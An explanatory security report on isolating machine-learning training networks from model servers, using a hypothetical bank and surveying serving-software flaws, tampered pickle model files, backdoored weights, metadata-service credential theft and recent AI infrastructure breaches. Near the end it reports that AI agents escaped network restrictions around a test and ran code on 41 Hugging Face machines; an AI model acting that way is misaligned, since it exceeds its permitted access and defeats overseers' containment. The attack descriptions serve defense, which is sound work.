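# Separating training and inference networks so that a compromised model server cannot reach training data

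## What do training and inference each hold, and what could an attacker on a model server want?

An organization that separates training from inference puts the machines that build its machine learning models in a different network segment from the machines that use those models to answer requests. A segment is a group of machines whose traffic to other groups must pass a control point such as a firewall. The separation is meant to keep an intruder who breaks into the inference machines from going on to copy the training data.

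Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that make up the finished model, using a body of data called the training corpus. The corpus includes raw records, the labels that give the right answer for each record, and any prepared copies the engineers made. Inference means running the model to answer requests. A model server is the software that loads the weights and answers requests with them, together with the machine it runs on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, likewise divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage.

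Suppose a bank has 10 million customers and keeps five years of their transactions. If the average customer makes 20 payments a month, that is 12 billion rows, most of them uninteresting on their own. The bank labels past payments with its later findings about which were fraudulent, and uses them to train a fraud model. The model receives one new payment at a time and returns a score for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The bank also runs a chat assistant on its website, using another company's language model that it fine-tuned on its support records. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller dataset. The support records are much smaller than the transaction data and consist of free text in which people explain their debts, divorces and lost cards.

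### What each side stores

*Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks that an IBM security team staged for clients, lists the usual parts of a training environment: notebooks in which data scientists write and run code, cloud machines that do the computing, a store for the output of every training run, and a registry that tracks the model versions fit for release. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open one system to another) are found throughout such an environment. Notebooks can hold them in plain text, and the training machines frequently carry keys to the company's central data stores. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by attacking them, adds that feature stores (systems that keep model inputs consistent between training and inference) and experiment trackers also hold data and credentials.

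Both training and inference systems hold the model's weights. The weights change during training, and engineers periodically save copies called checkpoints. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that weights in training stay on a few tightly managed clusters, whereas for inference operators copy the finished weights to many machines, often rented ones, and keep them in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. The server needs them in usable form because it computes every answer from them.

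To score a payment, the fraud model's server needs the weights, the payment and a few recent figures about the customer, but not the training data.

| | Training side | Inference side |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Five years of transactions, fraud labels, support records, prepared copies of all three | The payments and chat messages now in progress, plus any logs of earlier ones |
| Weights | Many checkpoints from many runs | One finished set per model, copied to each server |
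| Credentials | Keys to data stores, code and the model registry | The server's own account, plus any keys in its settings |
| Who connects | Data scientists, engineers, scheduled jobs | Anyone with a browser (assistant); the payment system (fraud model) |

### Who can connect in practice

The bank's assistant must accept text from strangers. The bank's fraud model is less exposed, because outsiders can send it only payments unless they first get inside the company. Many real model servers are more exposed than either, because their owners have left them open to the whole internet.

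Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year to find servers running Ollama, a widely used program for running language models on one's own machines. On the last day, 13 February 2026, 16,059 servers responded. The scans found 152,137 addresses over the year, but about a quarter appeared on only one day, and a machine that changes its address is counted more than once. Ollama's interface has no built-in login. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official container image opens the interface to the network, and tutorials routinely tell people to do the same by hand. Anyone who connects can query, add, copy and delete models.

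A broader count, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), found about 320,000 publicly reachable language model services across several kinds of serving software, over 40% of them on unencrypted connections. Many refused the researchers' requests, so not every reachable service was open to use. Both counts presumably include hobbyists as well as companies, and neither shows how a bank would set up its servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, trace the pattern to the serving software, which is commonly designed for a trusted network that the operator has to provide.

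### Three routes of attack

An attacker can come at the bank's data through a model server by three routes, and a network boundary affects each of them differently.

In a server takeover, the attacker runs their own code on the model server, through a flaw in the serving software or a powerful feature that its owner left open. They can then do whatever the server's own software can do, including opening connections to other machines. Network separation is meant for this kind of attack. It cannot prevent the break-in, since the server has to accept requests from somewhere, but it can limit which machines the attacker can reach next.

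File substitution means getting the server to load a tampered model file. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a program loads the file, as Hawkins describes. This code can give the attacker control of the server, and a network boundary contains that takeover as it would any other. A tampered file may also contain only altered weights, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word or pattern triggers different behavior. Firewall rules between the training and inference networks can't detect this, but it helps to control who can write to the location where servers fetch their models.

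The bank's chat assistant started out as another company's model, and the first machine to load that file was a training machine, next to the support records. Any malicious code in the file would start on the training side of the boundary. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies advise organizations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before considering them for tuning or deployment.

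An attacker using crafted inputs needs neither code nor a file. The attacker sends requests to an intact model, as any customer might, and chooses them so that the answers reveal something about the training data, such as a passage from a support record or whether a particular person's records were included. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model can leak in this way even if its makers kept the data confidential throughout training. A boundary between training and inference doesn't stop this, because the requests and answers pass through the interface that the bank opened on purpose. The exception is an assistant that can also search databases or operate other software. Crafted inputs may influence how it uses those connections, so the network rules that govern them matter.

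File substitution and crafted inputs both count as model manipulation, because in each the attacker works through the model. Published classifications differ slightly. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), for example, lists the training corpus, the serving infrastructure and user inputs as the entry points for attacks. But an attacker who plants bad examples in a training corpus is trying to change how the model behaves, and doesn't need to read anyone's data to do it.

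### What an intruder on the server would want

Some of what an intruder might want is already on the model server. *Securing the AI Agent* lists expensive computing time and the models themselves among the things an attacker could gain from an unprotected inference server, and *Inference-Layer Security* adds other users' prompts. For the bank, those prompts are customers' live conversations.

An attacker could want the weights because they condense the computing, data and engineering that went into the model, which is why NSA singles them out for protection. A criminal who steals a fraud model can also test payments on the copy until they find a kind that it lets through. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science on AI risk, the unpublished weights of leading models attract everyone from amateur hackers to states, though as of December 2025 there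 was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing them. Separating the server from the training data does not protect the weights, because the server itself holds them.

An attacker could also want credentials, and there is some direct evidence of this. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do to it, for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated a range of AI services and logged 24,192 requests. Most were simple probes, but 601, from three sources, carried a program built to collect credentials. The program would have searched the settings of everything running on the machine for around 80 likely credential names, requested the machine's own credentials from the cloud provider, and used those to open the organization's stores of secrets. Its published stages collect keys and include no step for taking weights or training data. It would have returned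 what it found in the reply to the attacker's own request, so monitoring outgoing connections would have missed it.

Three sources and one decoy cannot show how common this is, and Hammouchi and Lenzini do not claim that they can. The decoy also imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to models and so tends to hold more keys than a plain model server. But looking for keys first makes sense for an intruder on almost any server, because a key gives access to whatever its account can reach, while the server itself holds one model and the current requests.

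### From the server to the corpus

Lateral movement is an attacker's progress from the first compromised machine to others. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) illustrates it with the 2013 breach of an American retailer. Thieves obtained the login of a heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to the retailer's network so that it could monitor store temperatures. From there they got malware onto the tills and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. The contractor needed some access for its work, but not a path to the tills. CISA (2025), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, recommends dividing networks into small, isolated groups to limit lateral movement.

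Access in a modern data center depends on program accounts as well as firewalls. A program's workload identity is the account it runs under and whose permissions it holds. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains that applications must sign their requests to cloud services, and that it is hard to get keys safely onto every machine, especially those the cloud creates automatically. So an administrator defines a role with certain permissions and attaches it to the machine.

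The program then collects its credentials from the metadata service, which each rented machine can query for facts about itself. On Amazon's cloud these credentials are temporary, and AWS replaces them automatically before they expire. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query its version of the service can read every value there, including private keys that someone has written to it. Code that an attacker runs on the server can therefore read these values too, unless the operator has blocked its access to the service. The largest shares of the Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found were in networks belonging to cloud and hosting companies, so many of them may well have such a service.

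The harm depends on what the role permits. AWS acknowledges that people who create a role sometimes grant more than the application needs. A machine can have only one role, but any number of machines can share a role, so a busy team is tempted to create a single "machine learning" role and attach it to every machine.

An attacker's reach is the set of systems and data they can get to from a given machine. It includes everything on that machine, plus every system the machine can connect to over the network that either requires no credential or accepts one the attacker has. If any of those systems would let the attacker run code or obtain more credentials, their reach also includes whatever that new access lets them get to.

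Suppose the bank's chat assistant runs in the same network segment as the training machines and under the same role. An attacker who takes over the assistant's server can get credentials from the metadata service and use them to read all 12 billion rows in the transaction store, none of which the assistant needs. If the bank moves the server into its own segment but leaves the role alone, the attacker can no longer connect to the training machines. They can still read every transaction, though, if the data sits in cloud storage that accepts any request with valid credentials. To limit the attacker to the model weights and the conversations passing through the server, the bank must also give the server its own role, with permission to fetch only the model file.

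Keeping everything in the bank's own building would not by itself make it secure. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on hidden malicious behavior in models, notes that private hosting avoids the risks of sharing a provider with strangers, but that an intruder inside a company's own network could still tamper with its training data or models. For mature networks, NSA recommends testing which paths would let an intruder move between segments, then restricting those paths with strict access controls. At the bank, that test would start from the assistant's server, using the server's own credentials.

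## How do the network needs of training and inference differ?

The bank can close the paths from its assistant's server to the transaction store only if the server can do its work without them. That depends on what data training and inference each send, where they send it, and how fast it has to arrive.

### What training sends

Large models take too long to train on one machine, and many don't fit on one, so engineers spread the work over many accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. It uses that share to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The accelerators combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. A long run repeats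 this training step many thousands of times.

The operation that combines the gradients is an all-reduce. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on how training produces network traffic, explain the ring version, which suits large amounts of data. Each of N workers cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. In every round, each worker passes one piece to its neighbor in the ring, and the neighbor adds it to its own copy of that piece. After N − 1 rounds, every worker holds one piece that contains everybody's contribution. Another N − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around until all the workers have all of them. If the gradient has size M, each worker sends

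2 × (N − 1)/N × M

Suppose the bank's assistant has 70 billion weights and the bank fine-tunes all of them on eight machines. The gradient contains one number per weight, so at two bytes per number it takes up 140 GB. Each machine sends 14 pieces of 17.5 GB, or 245 GB per step. Adding machines hardly changes this, because the amount each one sends never exceeds twice the size of the gradient, or 280 GB.

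Some training puts less load on the network than this. Many companies fine-tune only a small set of added weights, and the bank could probably train its fraud model on one machine. But very large models need far more frequent exchanges. When engineers split the arithmetic inside each layer between accelerators, the accelerators have to swap intermediate results several times per layer. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, eight GPUs working on a small model combine about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds while the model processes its input.

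Workers in a training job must wait for the slowest one, so one congested link can delay the entire job. Training clusters therefore commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards read and write another machine's memory without involving its operating system. Meta (2024) reports that traffic on its training clusters consists of a few repetitive flows that switch on and off within milliseconds, and that each can fill a network card's whole capacity while active.

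The training machines also have to read the corpus. At 100 bytes a row, the bank's 12 billion transactions take up 1.2 TB, and a run may go through them several times. The training machines open the connections to the corpus themselves, and nobody outside the bank needs to connect to these machines.

### What inference sends

A model server mostly waits for requests. Juniper's *Inference Requirements*, design guidance from a network equipment maker, describes traffic between clients, applications, gateways, load balancers and the servers. The network has to deliver this traffic with a predictable delay and handle many requests at once.

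The best public record of such requests is the log released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026). It covers 6.12 billion requests that about 315,000 users sent to a commercial model-hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Its totals give an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request, where a token is a word or part of one. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the average request is 23 KB and the average answer is less than 2 KB. One of the bank's machines sends 245 GB in a single training step, equivalent to about 150 million such answers. The plain text of all the platform's answers that year comes to around 10 TB, which the bank's eight machines would together send in just over five steps.

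Requests also arrive unevenly. Traffic on the platform peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (in UTC), and most models received their requests in bursts. When a running copy of a model was overloaded, users waited much longer for an answer to begin, especially if their prompts were long. Operators respond by starting and stopping copies, and the log lists 875,921 copies over the year.

This platform serves developers, and much of its traffic is probably automated, since around half of the repeat requests from a user to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. The bank's assistant would get shorter prompts at a more human pace, but its customers could still connect at any time, from addresses the bank can't list in advance.

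Large models need several machines working together even to answer a question, which adds traffic between those machines. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the software that carries messages between GPUs for Meta's Llama 4 models. It reports that training runs several medium-to-large flows at the same time, while inference sends small to medium messages that need to arrive quickly. Its main example is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and each token goes to only a few of them. Distributing the tokens takes a few megabytes per exchange.

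With messages that small, most of the time goes to preparation. In one profile of such an exchange, the control messages and the commands to start the transfers took about 70% of the time, and waiting for the data took the other 30%. A faster link would have shortened only that wait. The messages are small only by training standards, since a few megabytes is more than a thousand times the size of an average answer.

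### Meta's two networks

Some companies already run separate networks for AI traffic, which could look like the separation the bank wants. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, in which each training machine at Meta connects to two networks through different cards. The frontend network carries checkpoints, logs and the training data coming in from storage. The backend network carries only traffic between GPUs, and each of the machine's eight GPUs has its own RDMA card for it.

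Meta split the networks for three reasons. It expected the two networks to develop at different speeds, their traffic made conflicting demands on routing, and a physically separate network gave RDMA the conditions it needs. These reasons concern performance and engineering convenience rather than security, and the design provides little security.

The training data travels over the frontend, so blocking access to the backend does not protect it. An intruder on a training machine would be on both networks anyway. Juniper's guidance also puts inference requests on the frontend. If the bank copied the two-network design and attached its model servers to the same frontend as its storage, nothing would separate the servers from the training data unless the bank added a control point.

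The backend is even less of a security boundary, because Meta built it to give any two GPUs in a cluster a fast path to each other. Si and colleagues describe a later version that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in neighboring buildings into one network. This connectivity helps training, but a network designed to contain an intruder would restrict it.

### When inference moves gigabytes

Training still involves far larger transfers than inference across the edge of the data center. Inside the data center, this difference has largely disappeared because operators have changed how they run large language models.

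A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip's memory read speed limits how fast it can do so. To avoid reprocessing the prompt for each new token, the server keeps a key-value cache (KV cache), which stores a key and a value for every token so far at each layer of the model. When processing later tokens, the model uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value is what that token contributes if it is relevant.

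Since the phases strain different parts of the hardware, operators increasingly run them on different machines. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, a paper on routing the resulting traffic, note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI runs its Kimi chatbot this way, and that the main open-source serving programs support it. But the prefill machine then has to send the whole cache to the decode machine before the answer can continue. The size of the cache per token is

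2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the heads are parallel lookups within a layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each, which gives 516,096 bytes per token, or 504 KB if a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the cache is 51.6 billion bytes. Lin and colleagues give this as 48 GB, which is right in binary units, and calculate that it would occupy a 400 Gbps link for 960 milliseconds. But network speeds use decimal units, so the transfer would take about 1.03 seconds. *Lynx* (2026), a paper on shrinking these transfers, reports that a 23.5 GB cache takes about two seconds at 100 Gbps and more than half a second at 400 Gbps.

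A prompt of 100,000 tokens is unusual, but many ordinary prompts together can also produce a lot of traffic. Llama 3.1 405B would produce a cache of about 3 GB for a prompt of average length in Nixon and colleagues' log. Around 80 such caches would equal the data that one of the bank's machines sends in a training step. The actual amount would often be lower, because a server can reuse the cache from earlier in the same conversation.

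Newer models may ease the problem by producing smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, covers models in which only some of the layers keep a cache that grows with the prompt. It reports that a trillion-parameter model of this kind needs 2.4 GB of cache for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 25 times as much. Caches of 2.4 GB could travel between data centers over ordinary Ethernet. In a deployment modeled from measured timings, a group of 32 prefill GPUs uses an average of 13 Gbps of a 100 Gbps connection.

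Many operators currently want RDMA for inference as well as training, so they may be inclined to buy one fast network and attach everything to it. If that network were like Meta's backend, a compromised model server would have a direct path to the training machines. RDMA also bypasses the operating system, including any firewall that runs there.

### What an allow-list can rely on

It is hard to tell from a transfer's size whether it is legitimate. Suppose the bank's support records consist of a million 4 KB conversations. The table shows how long various transfers would take over a single 400 Gbps connection at full speed.

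| Transfer | Size | Time at 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Average text answer | Under 2 KB | Under a microsecond |
| Cache for an average prompt, Llama 3.1 405B | 3 GB | 0.06 seconds |
| All the bank's support records | 4 GB | 0.08 seconds |
| Cache for a 100,000-token prompt, same model | 51.6 GB | 1 second |
| Gradients sent by one machine in one step | 245 GB | 5 seconds |
| All the bank's transactions | 1.2 TB | 24 seconds |

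When prefill and decode run on separate machines, answering one customer's question moves about as much data as copying all the support records onto a model server would. An alarm set at 4 GB would therefore go off all day. A slower network would not help much either, because copying the entire transaction store at a tenth of the speed would still take only four minutes. An alarm on traffic leaving the building is more promising because answers are so small.

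A model server has to accept requests that originate with outsiders, and a training machine doesn't. Unlike a training machine, the server doesn't have to read the corpus, because whatever the model learned from it is already in the model's weights. Both differences hold whether the bank uses RDMA or ordinary Ethernet, and whether it runs the assistant on one machine or twenty.

Network rules can also express these differences. A firewall mostly controls which machines may connect to which others, and an allow-list permits certain connections and refuses the rest. The assistant's list could be very short. Its servers accept requests from the bank's public gateway, fetch their model file from one store and send logs to one collector. If the bank splits prefill from decode, the serving machines also need to connect to one another. Customers connect from unpredictable addresses, but the list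 doesn't need to include them because every customer comes in through the gateway. The training store isn't on the list because the assistant doesn't need to connect to it.

The entries should name groups of machines or workload identities, because a list of individual addresses would soon be out of date on a busy platform like the one Nixon and colleagues studied. A list for the training side would be longer and harder to keep strict, because data scientists bring in new sources, download software and try things out, and each project changes what the machines need to reach.

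The distinction is weaker when a model needs company data to answer. The fraud model needs recent figures about the customer, and an assistant that can report a balance needs some route to the account system. Both look up one customer at a time, so the bank can put a small lookup service on the list and leave out the store that holds five years of everyone's transactions. Some training runs also include inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. The machines that generate those answers take no requests from customers, so the bank can treat them as part of training.

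## How do model servers get taken over, and what has been reachable from them?

A model server has to read model files and messages from other machines, no matter how short its allow-list is. Most of the published flaws that let intruders in are in how the serving software reads these files and messages.

### Files and messages that run code

To save an object or send it to another machine, a program first serializes it, turning it into a string of bytes. Some formats, such as JSON, hold only plain data like numbers and text. Python, the language of most machine learning software, comes with a more flexible format called pickle, which can store almost any object because it also stores instructions for rebuilding the object. An instruction can name a function and its inputs, and the program that loads the file calls that function.

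A pickle file can name any function, including one that runs system commands, so anyone who can write the file can run commands on the machine that loads it. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the command runs before the program can check what kind of object it has loaded. Suppose the bank saves its fraud model as a pickle file, as is common in Python. Anyone who can replace that file can take control of the fraud model's server the next time it loads the model.

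Pickles can also arrive in messages. A serving program often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, which pass work to one another through sockets (the points where a program accepts network connections). In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building on Meta's models, unpickled messages from anyone who could connect to it, so sending it a message was enough to run code on the server.

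In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo researcher Lumelsky (2025) reports finding nearly identical code in five more serving programs. Developers had copied some of it from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular serving program, opens with "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, but only some of them belonged to model servers, because plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses that messaging library.

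If the bank ran prefill and decode on separate machines, and those machines unpickled messages from any sender, an intruder who took over one machine could take over the others. Training machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning often run the same serving programs, so they could have the same weakness. That is a good reason to block connections from the serving segment to those training machines, even on ports that seem to carry only internal traffic.

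### Errors in handling memory

Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, uses separate processes that exchange data through a private area of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reported in August 2025 that one of Triton's error messages revealed the name of this area. Triton also lets clients pass large inputs through shared memory instead of over the network, but it did not check that the area a client named belonged to that client. An attacker without a login could therefore use the leaked name to read and change the server's private data, and then take control of the server.

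Wiz, a security company that Google owns, says attackers could use the flaw to steal models, intercept customer data and attack other systems. It withheld the last technical steps and did not report anyone using the flaw against a real company.

Ollama, whose internet-exposed servers Xu and colleagues counted, had a different problem. It loads models from GGUF files, which contain blocks of numbers and the stated size of each block. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported in May 2026 that versions before 0.17.1 did not check the stated sizes against the file's real length. If a stated size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the file's data into whatever came next in the server's memory. An attacker could retrieve the contents, which might include API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and other users' conversations.

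This flaw does not let an attacker run code, so it is not a takeover, though Ollama's lack of a login makes it easier to exploit. The Hacker News reports over 300,000 affected servers. That is far more than Xu and colleagues found, so that count may include machines that outsiders can't reach.

The table gives the status of each fix. The entries for the copied pickle code draw on both Lumelsky's report and The Hacker News' summary of it.

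| Software | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Unpickled messages from anyone | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Same | Safe engine became the default in May 2025; the old engine kept the flaw |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Same | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | Same | Fixed in June 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Same | Not fixed as of November 2025 |
| SGLang | Same | Only partly fixed as of November 2025 |
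| NVIDIA Triton | Let clients into private memory | Fixed in version 25.07, August 2025 |
| Ollama | Read past the end of a file | Fixed in version 0.17.1 |

Ollama's Windows updater also had two flaws that were still unfixed in May 2026. They could let an attacker run code on the computer, but only if the attacker controlled the updates it received. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, March 2026) reported more flaws in SGLang and a leak from an Amazon sandbox through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

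### What researchers reached in tests

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, from November 2024, describes two attacks on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for training and running models. The researchers carried out both in their own test project. Google already ran training jobs and finished models in separate projects that it managed.

The attack on the training side required only permission to create a custom training job, which runs code that the customer supplies. Google ran the job under a service account that, by default, could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and access every table in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and searching very large tables. At the bank, a contractor with permission to start training jobs could have read all 12 billion transactions. Nobody took over a model server in this attack, but it shows how much an intruder could gain by getting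 from a model server to a training machine.

To attack the serving side, the researchers altered a model so that deploying it gave them remote access. Their code then ran under Google's serving account, which had read-only access. Through that account, they could download the software packages of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models, and then copy the models from storage.

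The stolen files included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's console did not let customers export these. If the bank had used Vertex AI, an intruder on the fraud model's server could have copied the chat assistant's adapter as well. The adapter would contain weights shaped by the support records, but not the records themselves. Unit 42 did not report reading any of the customer's tables through the serving account. Google has since fixed both problems.

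*Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes an attack on the same service by someone with no access to the victim's project. Google's upload tool put new models in a storage location with a predictable name and did not check who owned that location. Unit 42 could create the location first, receive the victim's model and replace it with a tampered pickle file. It had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap before Google's service collected the file, and an automated function did it in 1.4 seconds.

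When the server loaded the tampered file, code in the file collected the server's credentials from the metadata service and sent them to the researchers. With those credentials, the researchers could read the models of other deployments, including one with its trained weights. They could also list all the victim's BigQuery datasets and tables by name and see which accounts had access to each dataset. Unit 42 did not report reading the contents of any table. An intruder at the bank could have used the same access to find out where it kept the transactions and which accounts to steal to reach them.

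Google finished the fix in version 1.148.0, released in April 2026. The tool now adds random characters to the storage location's name and checks who owns the location. These changes stop this attack, but they don't limit what the serving account can read. In both tests that account had the same name and could read other deployments' models, so an intruder who got in another way might still be able to read them.

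Only one group of researchers seems to have reached other people's stored datasets by running a model. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how they uploaded malicious models to the hosting services Hugging Face and Replicate, and to SAP AI Core, then broke out of the containers meant to keep each customer's programs apart. Across the three platforms, they reached millions of private items, including models, datasets and code. All three companies have since dealt with the weaknesses. These platforms run strangers' models next to other customers' data, which a bank wouldn't normally do on its own servers.

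### What intruders have reached

The clearest public case of criminals taking over a model server is the breach of NEAR AI, which runs open models for customers who want their requests kept private. According to the company's incident report (NEAR AI, 2026), an attacker ran code on one of its SGLang servers in November 2026. The attacker could have seen the requests the server was processing on 8 November, including those sent in a confidential mode designed to hide them even from the company.

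The attacker then got into an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired, and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. The logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

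The company has not explained how the attacker got from the server to those systems, which matters most for judging whether a network boundary would have helped. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the attacker broke in through an SGLang control function that updates a model's weights and can run data it receives as code. An administrator password should protect this function, but NEAR AI had never set one. The only protection was the proxy that passed on customers' requests, and a flaw in it let the attacker through.

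Outside reviewers had pointed out the missing password in August. Like the serving programs that Hammouchi and Lenzini studied, the software depended on a trusted network around it, and one faulty program was enough to breach that network. The company says it has repaired all its servers. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted two days after the attack that NEAR AI had not said which SGLang versions were affected or whether the project itself had released a fix.

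Other companies have lost prompts without any evidence that someone took over a model server. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies. Each contained a unique link or credential, so its use would show that someone had read that prompt, but not how they got it. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the thefts began in mid-July and that thieves made tens of thousands of requests with the planted Amazon keys.

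Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes a leak of customers' prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had kept samples of the prompts for testing, and that its coding agent accidentally published a credential that gave access to them. A more secure model server would not have prevented the leak.

Thieves have stolen customers' datasets too. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies, had two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, the thieves used stolen internal credentials. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and used that access to run their own program on those machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

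Fireworks AI's updated notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, lists "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" among the losses for a limited set of accounts. According to a Chinese news report on the notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the company found no evidence that anyone had taken prompts or answers from its inference service. It has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with additional network and storage protection.

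Hugging Face also had an intrusion, in July 2026, this time by AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* explains that the agents were OpenAI's. They had escaped the network restrictions around a test and ran code on 41 machines whose normal job is processing datasets.

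The table compares the tests with the intrusions. Its last column gives the limits that the researchers or companies reported, though an investigation may have missed something.

| Case | Entry point | Identity or access held | What they read | What they did not read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: *ModeLeak*, training job | Custom training code | Google's account for such jobs | Had access to all storage and BigQuery tables in the project | No limit reported within the project's storage and tables |
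| Test: *ModeLeak*, serving | Tampered model | Read-only serving account | All deployed models and adapters | No report of customer tables |
| Test: *Pickle in the Middle* | Model file swapped during upload | Serving account | Other models, table names, access lists, logs | No report of table contents |
| Test: hosting platforms, 2024 | Uploaded malicious models | A customer's container, then systems outside it | Other customers' models, datasets and code | No limits reported |
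| Intrusion: NEAR AI | Control function on an SGLang server | Code on the server; later access undisclosed | About 100 account records, data from 18 agents, possibly live requests | No sign of stored Private Chat conversations or files |
| Intrusion: Fireworks AI | Stolen credentials, then a cloud provider | Internal accounts and research machines | Secrets, billing data, some datasets and unfinished models | No sign of inference prompts or answers |
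| Intrusion: Hugging Face | Machines that process datasets | Code on 41 machines, plus exposed credentials | Some internal datasets and credentials | No sign of tampering with public models or datasets |

### Has anyone stolen a training corpus through a model server?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an intruder reaching training data from a compromised model server. Fireworks AI and Hugging Face both lost datasets, but the intruders reached them through staff credentials, research machines and data-processing machines. At NEAR AI, the intruder started from a model server and moved further into the company's systems, but took account details and chat history. NEAR AI runs models that other organizations have published, so there may have been no training corpus to find.

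The closest real case is older and less clear. In 2024 attackers broke into systems running Ray, a program that spreads computing work for training and inference over many machines. Its control panel did not require a login by default. According to a Russian news report, Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке*, the attackers tampered with models during training and got into internal networks and databases. The report does not identify a stolen training dataset. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that users should run Ray only inside a protected network.

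One reason for the lack of cases may be that thieves can make money faster from keys than from training data. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway, an application hosting company, and searched its customers' settings for names that looked like AI service keys. Railway estimated the unauthorized use at US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Wiz tracked two keys from another breach in the same wave, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that someone tried both within 30 minutes of the theft. Selling access to a model takes much less effort than finding a buyer for five years of bank transactions, although those would be valuable to a fraudster.

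Companies may also miss a theft or discover it late. Fireworks at first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' datasets or training data, then revised that statement about a month later. Uber, a Fireworks customer, had set up alerts for unauthorized access to its data there, but they did not go off because the thieves were using Fireworks' own credentials (UA.News, *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*). The bank could have the same problem if an intruder read the transaction store through the model server's own account, which has permission to make those requests.

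## How is a model server cut off from training data?

To read the transaction store from a compromised server, an intruder needs a route to the store and a credential that the store accepts. If the bank has encrypted the data, the intruder also needs permission to use the decryption key. The bank can block this path by denying the intruder any one of these. But there are usually several paths between a server and the data, some through other machines, and the bank has to block them all.

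### The bank's systems as a graph

A security team can find the paths open to an attacker by drawing the bank's systems as a graph. Each machine or data store is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if an attacker who controls A could get into B. The attacker can reach every point that the arrows lead to from a machine they control.

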